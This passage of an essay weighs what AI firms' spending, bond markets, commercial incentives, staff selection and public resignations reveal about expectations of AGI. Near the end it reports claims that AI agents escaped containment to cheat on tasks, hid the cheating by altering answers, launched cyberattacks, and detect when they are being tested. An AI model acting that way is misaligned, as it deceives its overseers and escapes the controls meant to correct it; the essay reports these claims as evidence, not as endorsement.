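In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call investment of this kind the "market weight signal" and treat it as an implicit forecast by firms with "skin in the game". Language models wrote most of the draft under the researchers' direction. The report compares the spending, over $300 billion a year at the time of writing, with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade. This sets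 several firms' whole infrastructure budgets against a single project, but even a fairer comparison would not make the two booms look similar in size.

Sarma and colleagues also have three reservations about the signal, one of which is circularity. The firms that invest most are often those that make the boldest forecasts, so a firm's spending and its forecast are not independent evidence.

A firm may also spend because falling behind its competitors would be catastrophic, even if it hasn't concluded that transformative AI is near. This is the effect of L in the formula above, and it can affect every large firm at once, even before any of them imitates the others.

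Their remaining reservation is that a few very rich firms have few comparably attractive places to put their money. The real cost of a project is what the money would have earned elsewhere. The threshold for the $50 billion prize is 2.6% if the best alternative use of $1 billion is worth $1.3 billion, and 1.4% if it is worth only $700 million. This reservation was stronger when the firms were paying out of spare cash. A firm with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or find outside money, and a firm that borrows can always choose to borrow less.

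Customers are already paying for AI, which is also a simpler explanation for much of the spending. Chittum reported that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded what the company could supply. Some headline commitments also cover more than AI. According to Fortune, Meta's promise to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028 includes its domestic business operations and new hires.

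So the spending is strong evidence that these firms expect to sell a great deal of computing over the next few years. It is much weaker evidence that they expect AGI by any particular date, since they would need many of the same buildings if AI only became a very useful office tool.

### What bond investors expect

Investors with no connection to AI also have money at stake. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. Thousands of such investors help set these rates, and those who lend for 30 years have to consider what might happen in that time.

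The reasoning starts from why people save. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, you have less reason to put money aside now. If you expect everyone to be dead in ten years, you also have less reason to put money aside. Either way people save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, captures this. With a term for the risk of death, it is

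r = ρ + m + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, m is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% and no risk of extinction. With growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI that goes well, it is 31%. With growth of 2% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it is 13%. Investors who thought these outcomes merely possible would push rates up by less.

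Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them. The three economists tested the link with interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that period or the markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin on 31 March 2026 put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it within the normal range and far below what one would see if investors shared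 the beliefs of people in San Francisco. He limited this claim to very rapid growth, because it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth. He also thought AI firms' borrowing was probably already raising rates, which would make part of the rise a side effect of their capital spending.

Later research has made the test harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would rise if each release made investors expect faster growth. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

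Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, when forecasters moved the date later. The sample is small, and one pair of releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping any single date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

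Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, though they can't say what investors expect it to do. In their simplest model, an average AI release either lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. They find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations. Good news about AI might increase the wealth of the rich, who save more, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Björkegren (2025) complicates the interpretation further in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

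The economist Caleb Maresca has challenged the theory itself. In his model, AI that can automate most human labour moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his main result, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. That growth is still well short of the 30% that Chow and colleagues had in mind. But if Maresca is right, a low interest rate no longer shows that investors doubt AI will transform the economy. Low rates also don't contradict the firms' spending, since the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point in Wachter and Wachter's model.

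### Paying to find out

A firm can also fund research into an idea to find out whether it works. Google did this with cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy at close to room temperature. Two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced in 1989 that they had seen it happen, but most physicists soon dismissed the claim because other laboratories couldn't reproduce it. In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation, which eventually involved about 30 researchers and cost around $10 million. The team didn't disclose the work until it published the results in *Nature* in 2019.

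The researchers tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as advocates say fusion requires. They also fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium and looked for tritium, a product of fusion. Finally, they heated metal powders in hydrogen and measured whether more heat came out than went in. The powders gave no excess heat in 420 tests, and the ion experiments produced no sign of tritium from fusion. The team couldn't make stable palladium samples with enough deuterium, so that version of the claim remained partly untested. The researchers reported no evidence of cold fusion, though they had built better instruments for measuring heat.

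Google did not need to believe in cold fusion to fund the programme, though reporters could have written that it did if they had learned of the programme in 2016. A working source of cheap, clean energy might be worth $1 trillion, so a $10 million test is worth running if the chance of success is above 0.001%. The new instruments would have had some value whatever the result, which lowers the threshold further. A firm that was already certain either way would have had no use for the test.

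The same reading fits Anthropic's research on AI welfare, which the firm introduced by saying how uncertain it was. It fits the data centres less well, because nobody needs to spend $200 billion a year to find out whether a forecast is right.

### A firm is not one mind

All these calculations treat the firm as a single person with a single probability. That assumption is most reasonable for capital spending, because the chief executive and the board must approve a $200 billion budget. A research paper may need little more than the approval of its author and a colleague.

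Google DeepMind employs both Alexander Lerchner, who has written a paper denying that a program can be conscious, and Henry Shevlin, who takes machine consciousness seriously. Lerchner argues that a physical process counts as a computation only if someone has decided which of its states stand for which symbols. He concludes that computation depends on an existing mind to interpret it, and so can't be what creates the mind.

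Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Lerchner's conclusion is compatible with that prediction, because a system could do nearly all intellectual work without experiencing anything. 404 Media thought the conclusion appeared to conflict with the story that Hassabis and other AI chief executives tell, but Lerchner's disagreement is with researchers who think software might be conscious.

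A laboratory that employs people on both sides may not know the answer. If it were convinced Lerchner was right, it would have little reason to pay others to look for consciousness in its models, except to reassure the public or to understand why users think a chatbot has feelings. Even if it were convinced he was wrong, it could still publish his paper, since research laboratories often let their scientists disagree. An outsider who saw only the paper, or only Shevlin's appointment, would have formed a confident but mistaken idea of what DeepMind believes.

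### A visit to the Institute of Noetic Sciences

A meeting can require even less approval than a paper. In May 2025 a manager from Google DeepMind visited the Institute of Noetic Sciences in Novato, California, which studies consciousness, including controversial claims that the mind can directly affect matter. The institute's own account of the meeting, *Google DeepMind Visits IONS* (2025), doesn't name the manager.

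By this account, DeepMind asked for the meeting, and the manager belonged to its working group on AI consciousness. Three of the institute's staff, including its president, attended in person, and three more people joined remotely. They discussed whether AI could help unify rival theories of consciousness and how to test an AI system for awareness. They also discussed experiments on whether an AI system could act as an observer in quantum physics, "potentially modifying reality" in ways that would hint at consciousness. The institute holds that consciousness requires real randomness of the kind found in quantum events, which would rule out ordinary language models.

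The institute described its talks with DeepMind as conversations, with "no formal agreement, no project underway". But it also called the fact that they were happening "a sign of progress", and reported that the manager saw a potentially transformative opportunity in working with such a team. All of this comes from the institute, which had more to gain from the association than DeepMind did.

If the account is accurate, someone at DeepMind was curious enough to spend a day in Novato. If that day cost the firm $2,000 and a useful collaboration would have been worth $1 million, the trip made sense at any chance of success above 0.2%. The manager could have gone while thinking the institute's views on quantum physics were almost certainly wrong. A joint experiment that DeepMind funded and put its name to would have been better evidence of interest. But Google funded and put its name to the cold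 fusion programme, and that didn't show that it expected the idea to work.

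## How do commercial incentives and the selection of staff weaken the evidence?

Even when a firm states a forecast outright, so that nobody has to infer its views from a hire or a visit, the statement can be poor evidence. A firm that sells AI may profit from saying that AI will soon be very powerful, whether or not that is true. Such incentives affect what people let themselves believe as well as what they say. Selection can also weaken the evidence, because the firm's staff may be people who already believed the forecast when they joined.

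### Announcements a firm would make anyway

Suppose a firm has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if this is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the announcement should hardly change a reader's confidence that AGI is near.

The firm doesn't have to be lying. Suppose that if it went only by its research, it would make the announcement 75% of the time if AGI were near and 50% of the time if it weren't. That is a ratio of 1.5. Now suppose the firm also needs to raise money, and that 80% of the time this need would lead it to make the announcement whatever the research suggested. The probability of the announcement is then

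- if AGI is near: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95%
- if AGI is not near: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%

The research is as informative as before, but outsiders can no longer learn much about it from the announcement. They would learn more from the firm's silence, which has a likelihood ratio of 5/10 and would lower a credence of 10% to about 5%.

In this example a stronger incentive pushes the ratio towards 1 but never below it, so a reader who distrusts the firm should ignore the announcement rather than treat it as a sign that AGI is far away. The announcement could be such a sign, however, if the firm exaggerates more when its research is going badly.

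### A firm full of believers

Suppose a firm's staff all say exactly what they think. The firm can hire from a pool of 10,000 engineers. If AGI is near, 3,000 of them believe it is, and if it isn't, 2,000 still believe it is. The firm needs 500 people and hires only believers, perhaps because nobody else applies. It can fill every post either way, so its staff will all believe AGI is near whether or not it is, and their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

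Ten engineers picked at random would be far more informative than the 500 sincere colleagues, who leave a reader's credence at 10%. Each engineer who believed that AGI was near would contribute a likelihood ratio of 30/20, or 1.5. If all ten did, the combined ratio would be about 58, which would raise the reader's credence from 10% to 87%.

Removing the financial incentive would not correct for selection, because staff who already held the firm's view when they joined would say the same thing if they had nothing to sell. Kurzweil's salary from Google, for example, can't explain a forecast he made before he worked there. An outsider would learn more from staff who joined as sceptics and changed their minds after working with unreleased models, since the firm didn't select them for the view they now hold.

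In the mid-2010s the research project AI Impacts tried to estimate how much this kind of selection had distorted AI forecasts. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* used a collection of public predictions that included 41 made since 2000. The median forecast for human-level AI from people working specifically on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field, although that comparison rested on a small and ambiguous sample. Futurists were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers.

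AI Impacts treated these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. It concluded that pooled forecasts were probably too early by decades, because the most optimistic groups also made most of the predictions. But it could not rule out that AGI researchers expected faster progress because they knew more. AI's progress since then makes that explanation look more plausible. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, which suggests that neither selection nor expertise had much effect.

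### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

Money can influence who works in a whole field as well as who works at a firm. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. These set off most heart attacks, so many cardiologists thought that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested the drugs by counting deaths, which was slow and expensive. Joel Morganroth and others counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

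Drug companies funded Morganroth's side and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. The companies cancelled their contracts with another researcher after he identified potentially deadly side effects. Counting heartbeats gradually became the default method, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, so they had no need to corrupt him.

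Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen even if funding never affected anyone's judgment. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and giving nothing. On average, patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it.
2. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
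3. Researchers use different methods, so the drug's apparent success rate varies from one to another.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the methods of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look sufficiently good, for example by putting its success rate above 48%.

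To see the effect of the last two steps, suppose one researcher has just left and the other 19 each run 75 trials a round. Each has about a 5% chance of passing their methods on to the newcomer. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by one of them, that person's chance rises to more than 11%.

In the simulations, company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding lowered their chances further. It had no such effect when everyone used the same methods, because the company then had nobody to favour. Adding a public funder that rewarded productivity made the right answer even less likely, because company money had made its recipients more productive. A public funder that ignored company-paid trials when judging applicants made the right answer more likely.

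An AI firm could have a similar effect by giving computing power to researchers who measure progress with benchmark scores. Such scores are quick to obtain, as heartbeat counts were, but it can take years to find out whether AI makes a hospital work better. The model can't show how often this misleads a field, because Holman and Bruner assumed that the company's product was worse, whereas some AI methods have attracted money because they worked.

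### Drug trials and share recommendations

Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship relates to published results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

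Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored medical studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). They rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. Standard checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

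A favourable result from a sponsored trial can be weaker evidence that a drug works than one from an independent trial. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and half of all independent trials are favourable. If sponsored trials are favourable 1.27 times as often, 63.5% of them are favourable. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, 47% of those drugs get a favourable result, and the likelihood ratio falls to 80/47, or 1.7.

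But companies may sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising. If 72.5% of their drugs work, honest trials would also be favourable 63.5% of the time, and the ratio would still be 4. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, but we can't tell from the figure of 1.27 alone how much to discount sponsored trials.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

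Share recommendations are easier to assess, because later prices show how good the advice was. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter manages the sale. The bank's own analysts may then advise investors to buy the shares. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts made 214 "buy" recommendations on them within a year, 112 of which came from the lead underwriter. The average returns, compared with those of companies of similar size, were:

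| Period | Underwriter recommended the shares | Another bank recommended the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| 3 days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| 12 months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Share prices rose less when underwriters recommended a stock than when other banks did, so investors may have discounted the underwriters' advice slightly, but this difference could be chance. The gap in returns over 12 months was statistically significant, so any discount was too small. Differences in skill between banks don't explain this gap, because for 12 of 14 banks, the shares they recommended did better when another bank had been the underwriter. Michaely and Womack also found that a recommendation from a bank other than the underwriter predicted better returns over two years, but one from the underwriter did not.

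Analysts had a clear incentive, because those who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. But selection could produce the same pattern, because companies may choose the bank that already thinks most highly of them. Michaely and Womack couldn't separate these explanations with their data, so they asked 26 finance professionals which was more likely. Of these, 23 chose the incentive explanation, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, even though it reflected badly on their own industry. The poll only shows what people in finance believed.

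Later changes in the rules provide better evidence. From 2002 American regulators barred banks from tying analysts' pay to underwriting deals and restricted contact between the two departments. European countries adopted their own rules a few years later. Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023), in *Analysts' Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, studied companies that went public between 1994 and 2014 and found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic than others before the rules but not after. When only the American rules were in force, analysts at American banks were restrained even in Europe, while those at European banks remained optimistic. If companies' choice of bank had been the whole explanation, changing how banks paid and supervised their analysts should have made less difference.

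In Michaely and Womack's sample, shares recommended by their own underwriters did worse than shares recommended by other banks. *Conflict or Credibility* defends the old system, arguing that an underwriter's favourable research could credibly signal good inside information that the company could not safely publish itself. Underwriters probably did know more about their clients, but if their recommendations had mainly conveyed good inside information, the shares they recommended should have done better than the others.

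These studies don't show how much to discount an AI firm's forecast. Researchers could compare thousands of drug trials and check share prices a year later, but they can't yet do either with long-range AI forecasts. Michaely and Womack could also compare each bank's advice on its own clients with its advice on other companies. An AI firm's forecasts of AGI don't allow that comparison because they all concern its own business.

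### The dispute over "the AI timelines scam"

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that incentives were biasing forecasts of AGI toward dates that were too early. She called this "the AI timelines scam" ("timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive). Her main point was that a project is easier to fund if it seems likely to succeed soon. For instance, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union backed it with €1.3 billion.

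Taylor also thought that secrecy and the treatment of critics protected forecasts that AGI would come soon. One AI organisation said that AGI would probably come within 20 years, but that revealing many of its reasons would speed up the work. An outsider couldn't tell such an organisation from one with no good reasons. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, prominent researchers complained that he offered no alternative. Taylor pointed out that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to propose. She thought most of the distortion came from self-deception rather than conscious lying, and she accepted that some researchers might have private evidence that AGI was near.

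Several readers objected to the word "scam" for that reason. One added that most people they knew who thought AGI was near worked for nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. Another answered that nonprofits and academics have incentives too, since people seek more advice from experts when a technology seems both promising and dangerous.

Other readers pointed to the sceptics' incentives. AI researchers had lived through periods when funding collapsed after the field promised too much, and some feared that talk of AGI would cause another collapse. Calling AGI distant therefore seemed scientifically respectable. A researcher could also attract much of the same funding, with fewer awkward questions, by saying that AGI was far away but that more limited AI would be very valuable.

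Taylor was right that a firm's need for money makes its forecast weaker evidence. She did not show that forecasts were too early overall, because that depends on which of these pressures was stronger, and nobody in the dispute measured them. Six years later, one participant wrote that they had badly underestimated AI's practical impact and that AI's boosters had been broadly right in 2019, whatever their motives.

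Incentives have more influence on forecasts that nobody can check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises so vague and distant that they keep attracting investment without being tested. The argument is theoretical and based on statements by AI leaders, not a measurement. It applies better to visions of a transformed civilisation than to a forecast about jobs within five years.

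### The softer job forecasts of 2026

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also said unemployment, then about 4%, could reach 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that many jobs would go away, but that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic a year later. On 26 May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney that AI would not cause a "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). CommBank, which hosted the event, quoted him in *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) as saying OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. The same month, Amodei said that if AI automated 90% of a job,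 people would do the other 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive.

The cynical explanation for the change of tone is that both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, noted that each had an estimated valuation of $1 trillion. A firm that needs investors, customers and political support has good reason not to say that its product will put people out of work. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), listed the planned share sales among the reasons for the change, along with growing public hostility to AI and employment figures that showed no collapse in jobs.

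Some evidence could also have changed an honest forecaster's mind. Rogelberg cited the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong about* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had written that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion that the Yale researchers did not share.

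People with no share sale ahead of them changed their views too. Microsoft has been a public company for decades, yet its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also retreated from his comments about automating white-collar work, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*. In a survey of chief executives, the share expecting AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026). In the Journal report, the economist David Autor suggested that technology leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, and may also have realised that saying your product will wreck the economy is bad business.

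Some of the evidence was worrying. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, and several cited AI as a reason. Wallstreetcn reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 American jobs a month over the previous year, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. Amodei's original forecast had not failed either, since its five-year period runs until 2030. He wrote in June 2026 that lasting job losses were still possible and that he had given his warning so that governments and businesses would have time to adapt.

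The share sales may well have affected how Altman and Amodei spoke, but their statements are little evidence for the cynical explanation. Some critics had called the earlier warnings a form of advertising. Someone who attributes the warnings to marketing and the reassurances to the share sales could have explained almost anything the two men said.

A reader who has seen the employment figures also learns little more about jobs from Altman's change of mind, unless OpenAI has unpublished data on how companies use its models. Altman's other reason was that, after trying to let AI answer his email and Slack messages, he went back to writing the replies himself because he cared about his dealings with people. Many chief executives may feel the same way, but their preference is weak evidence about the future of other jobs, such as junior accounting.

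## Do warnings and resignations from inside AI firms count for more?

American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand reports of what someone said. They make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement damaged the speaker's own interests, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Many readers apply similar reasoning when a researcher resigns from an AI firm and warns that its work is dangerous. The warning can be better evidence than a firm's announcement, provided that the researcher lost something by giving it and was in a position to know.

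### When a sacrifice shows sincerity

Economists call an act like resigning in protest a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a degree could reveal ability to employers even if students learned nothing useful, as long as able people found the degree easier to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would reveal nothing. Likewise, a resignation shows that someone believes a warning only if leaving is easier, all things considered, for people who believe it than for people who don't.

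Let c be what a researcher gives up by resigning with a public warning, and b what anyone would gain by doing so, such as fame or a new job. Let g be the extra value of leaving to someone who sincerely thinks the firm is endangering the world. A sincere researcher resigns if b + g is greater than c, and an insincere one resigns if b alone is greater than c. Only the sincere resign when

b < c < b + g

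Suppose a researcher who resigns would lose shares worth $1 million and gain fame worth $300,000, and that a sincere researcher would also gain a clear conscience worth $2 million. Only a sincere researcher would leave. If a book deal raised the value of fame to $1.5 million, an insincere one would leave too. Without the book deal, if the shares were worth $3 million, even a sincere researcher would stay.

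Resignations are harder to interpret when researchers give up shares in the firm. A researcher who thinks AI is overhyped may expect the shares to fall, and so expect to lose little by giving them up. One who expects superintelligence soon may think the shares will be worth many times more, if humanity survives. Giving up shares is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be powerful, and better evidence that the researcher thinks the work is morally wrong.

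Even a perfectly sincere warning is limited evidence that the warning is true. Suppose a researcher has a 70% chance of believing a warning if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Suppose also that 60% of believers would repeat the warning in conversation, and so would 40% of non-believers. Hearing it should raise a reader's credence from 10% to about 11%. Now suppose that 5% of believers would resign over it, but only 0.5% of non-believers. A resignation should raise the reader's credence from 10% to 15%. If the reader knew for certain that the researcher believed the warning, the figure would be only 16%.

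A reader can judge a person's sincerity by how much money they gave up and what they did next. Whether a sincere person is also likely to be right depends on what information they had and whether the warning concerned their own work.

### What four people gave up

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and told interviewers he was getting too old for detailed technical work. A decade earlier, he and two students had sold a start-up to Google for $44 million. Resigning cost him little money, but he sacrificed some pride in telling the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

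Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put his shares at about $1.7 million, which was most of what his family owned. OpenAI dropped the policy after a public outcry, so he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. He also benefited from leaving, since he later became well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, but that benefit was uncertain when he risked the $1.7 million.

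Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said he was leaving the AI industry altogether. His announcement drew more than 115 million views. He left two months before any of his shares in the firm would have become his to keep, and Mills (2026), in the Axios story *Scoop*, quoted him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." The timing is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who wanted only attention could have waited until November and got the shares too. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for just four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he hadn't given up his whole financial stake in the industry.

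It is harder to say what David Robinson gave up when he left OpenAI that autumn. He had been there for three and a half years, so many of his shares had probably vested. He published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), an interview for American public radio, followed a week later. Publicity of that kind might be a reward or an ordeal, depending on the person.

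Someone's next job can also make leaving easier. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He warned in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that humanity might not survive the transition to superintelligence. An AI evaluator has more work if people think AI is dangerous. But someone who sincerely feared AI would also want that job, so Benton's choice is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern.

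### What they could have known

Of the four warnings, Robinson's was the closest to its author's own work. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted AI firms to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as systems become more capable. He pointed to OpenAI's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was well placed to know whether his team had enough time, but less well placed to predict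 how large future failures would be.

Coxon was better placed to know some of his claims than others. He wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He could know that from talking to them, and a senior colleague soon confirmed much of it. He also told Mills that models' ability to detect when they are being tested was a daily fact of the work, which he could observe too. He feared that Anthropic would have to compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but said he hadn't seen it do so. His work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would teach him more about how fast models improve than about whether people will lose control of them.

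The colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger didn't resign, so he gave up no shares, and his estimate is a personal guess about something with no precedent. But his admission about the plan may be the most useful statement in the episode, because making such a plan is his job and it was embarrassing for his employer that he didn't have one.

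Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. His two years there gave him some basis for judging that. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, but he had published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined. OpenAI tended to recruit people who already expected AGI, which explains part of his view. His resignation shows that he held that view firmly, but not that he formed it because of something secret he learned at the company.

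Hinton said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. His change of mind makes his testimony more interesting than that of someone who had always expected such AI soon. But much of his reasoning was public. He argued that many copies of a digital model can share whatever one of them learns, which human brains can't do. A reader who can assess that argument learns less from Hinton's leaving Google.

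### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Sceptics argue that a chief executive's warning about AI is not a statement against interest. If a car maker warned that its brakes might fail, people would buy another car. If an AI firm warns that its product might one day outwit humanity, investors conclude that the product will be extremely powerful, and customers who only want help with a spreadsheet have no reason to stop using it. On this account, the firm's share price rises long before any harm would occur. The warning also makes the speaker look responsible, and it may encourage rules that large firms can afford to follow and small competitors can't.

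Coxon evidently thought the suspicion was reasonable, because he insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and cited his lost shares as evidence. The suspicion does weaken warnings from people who still own a large part of the firm. It explains much less about Kokotajlo, who refused to promise silence about a company when it could still take his shares. It also doesn't explain Hubinger's remark about the missing plan well, because a firm can advertise how powerful its AI is without admitting that it doesn't know how to control it.

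One reply to the sceptics is that warnings could hurt the firms they come from, by inviting regulation that delays or forbids their products. This reply is good when someone asks for a rule that would stop their own firm's next model, but weak when a firm asks for rules it already follows. In an open letter in Transformer (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio noted that AI companies ask for regulation, but he didn't expect enough of it to come in time. If the firms don't expect it either, they risk little by asking.

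Another reply is that people with nothing to sell say similar things. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. By his account, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave the Council very similar speeches.

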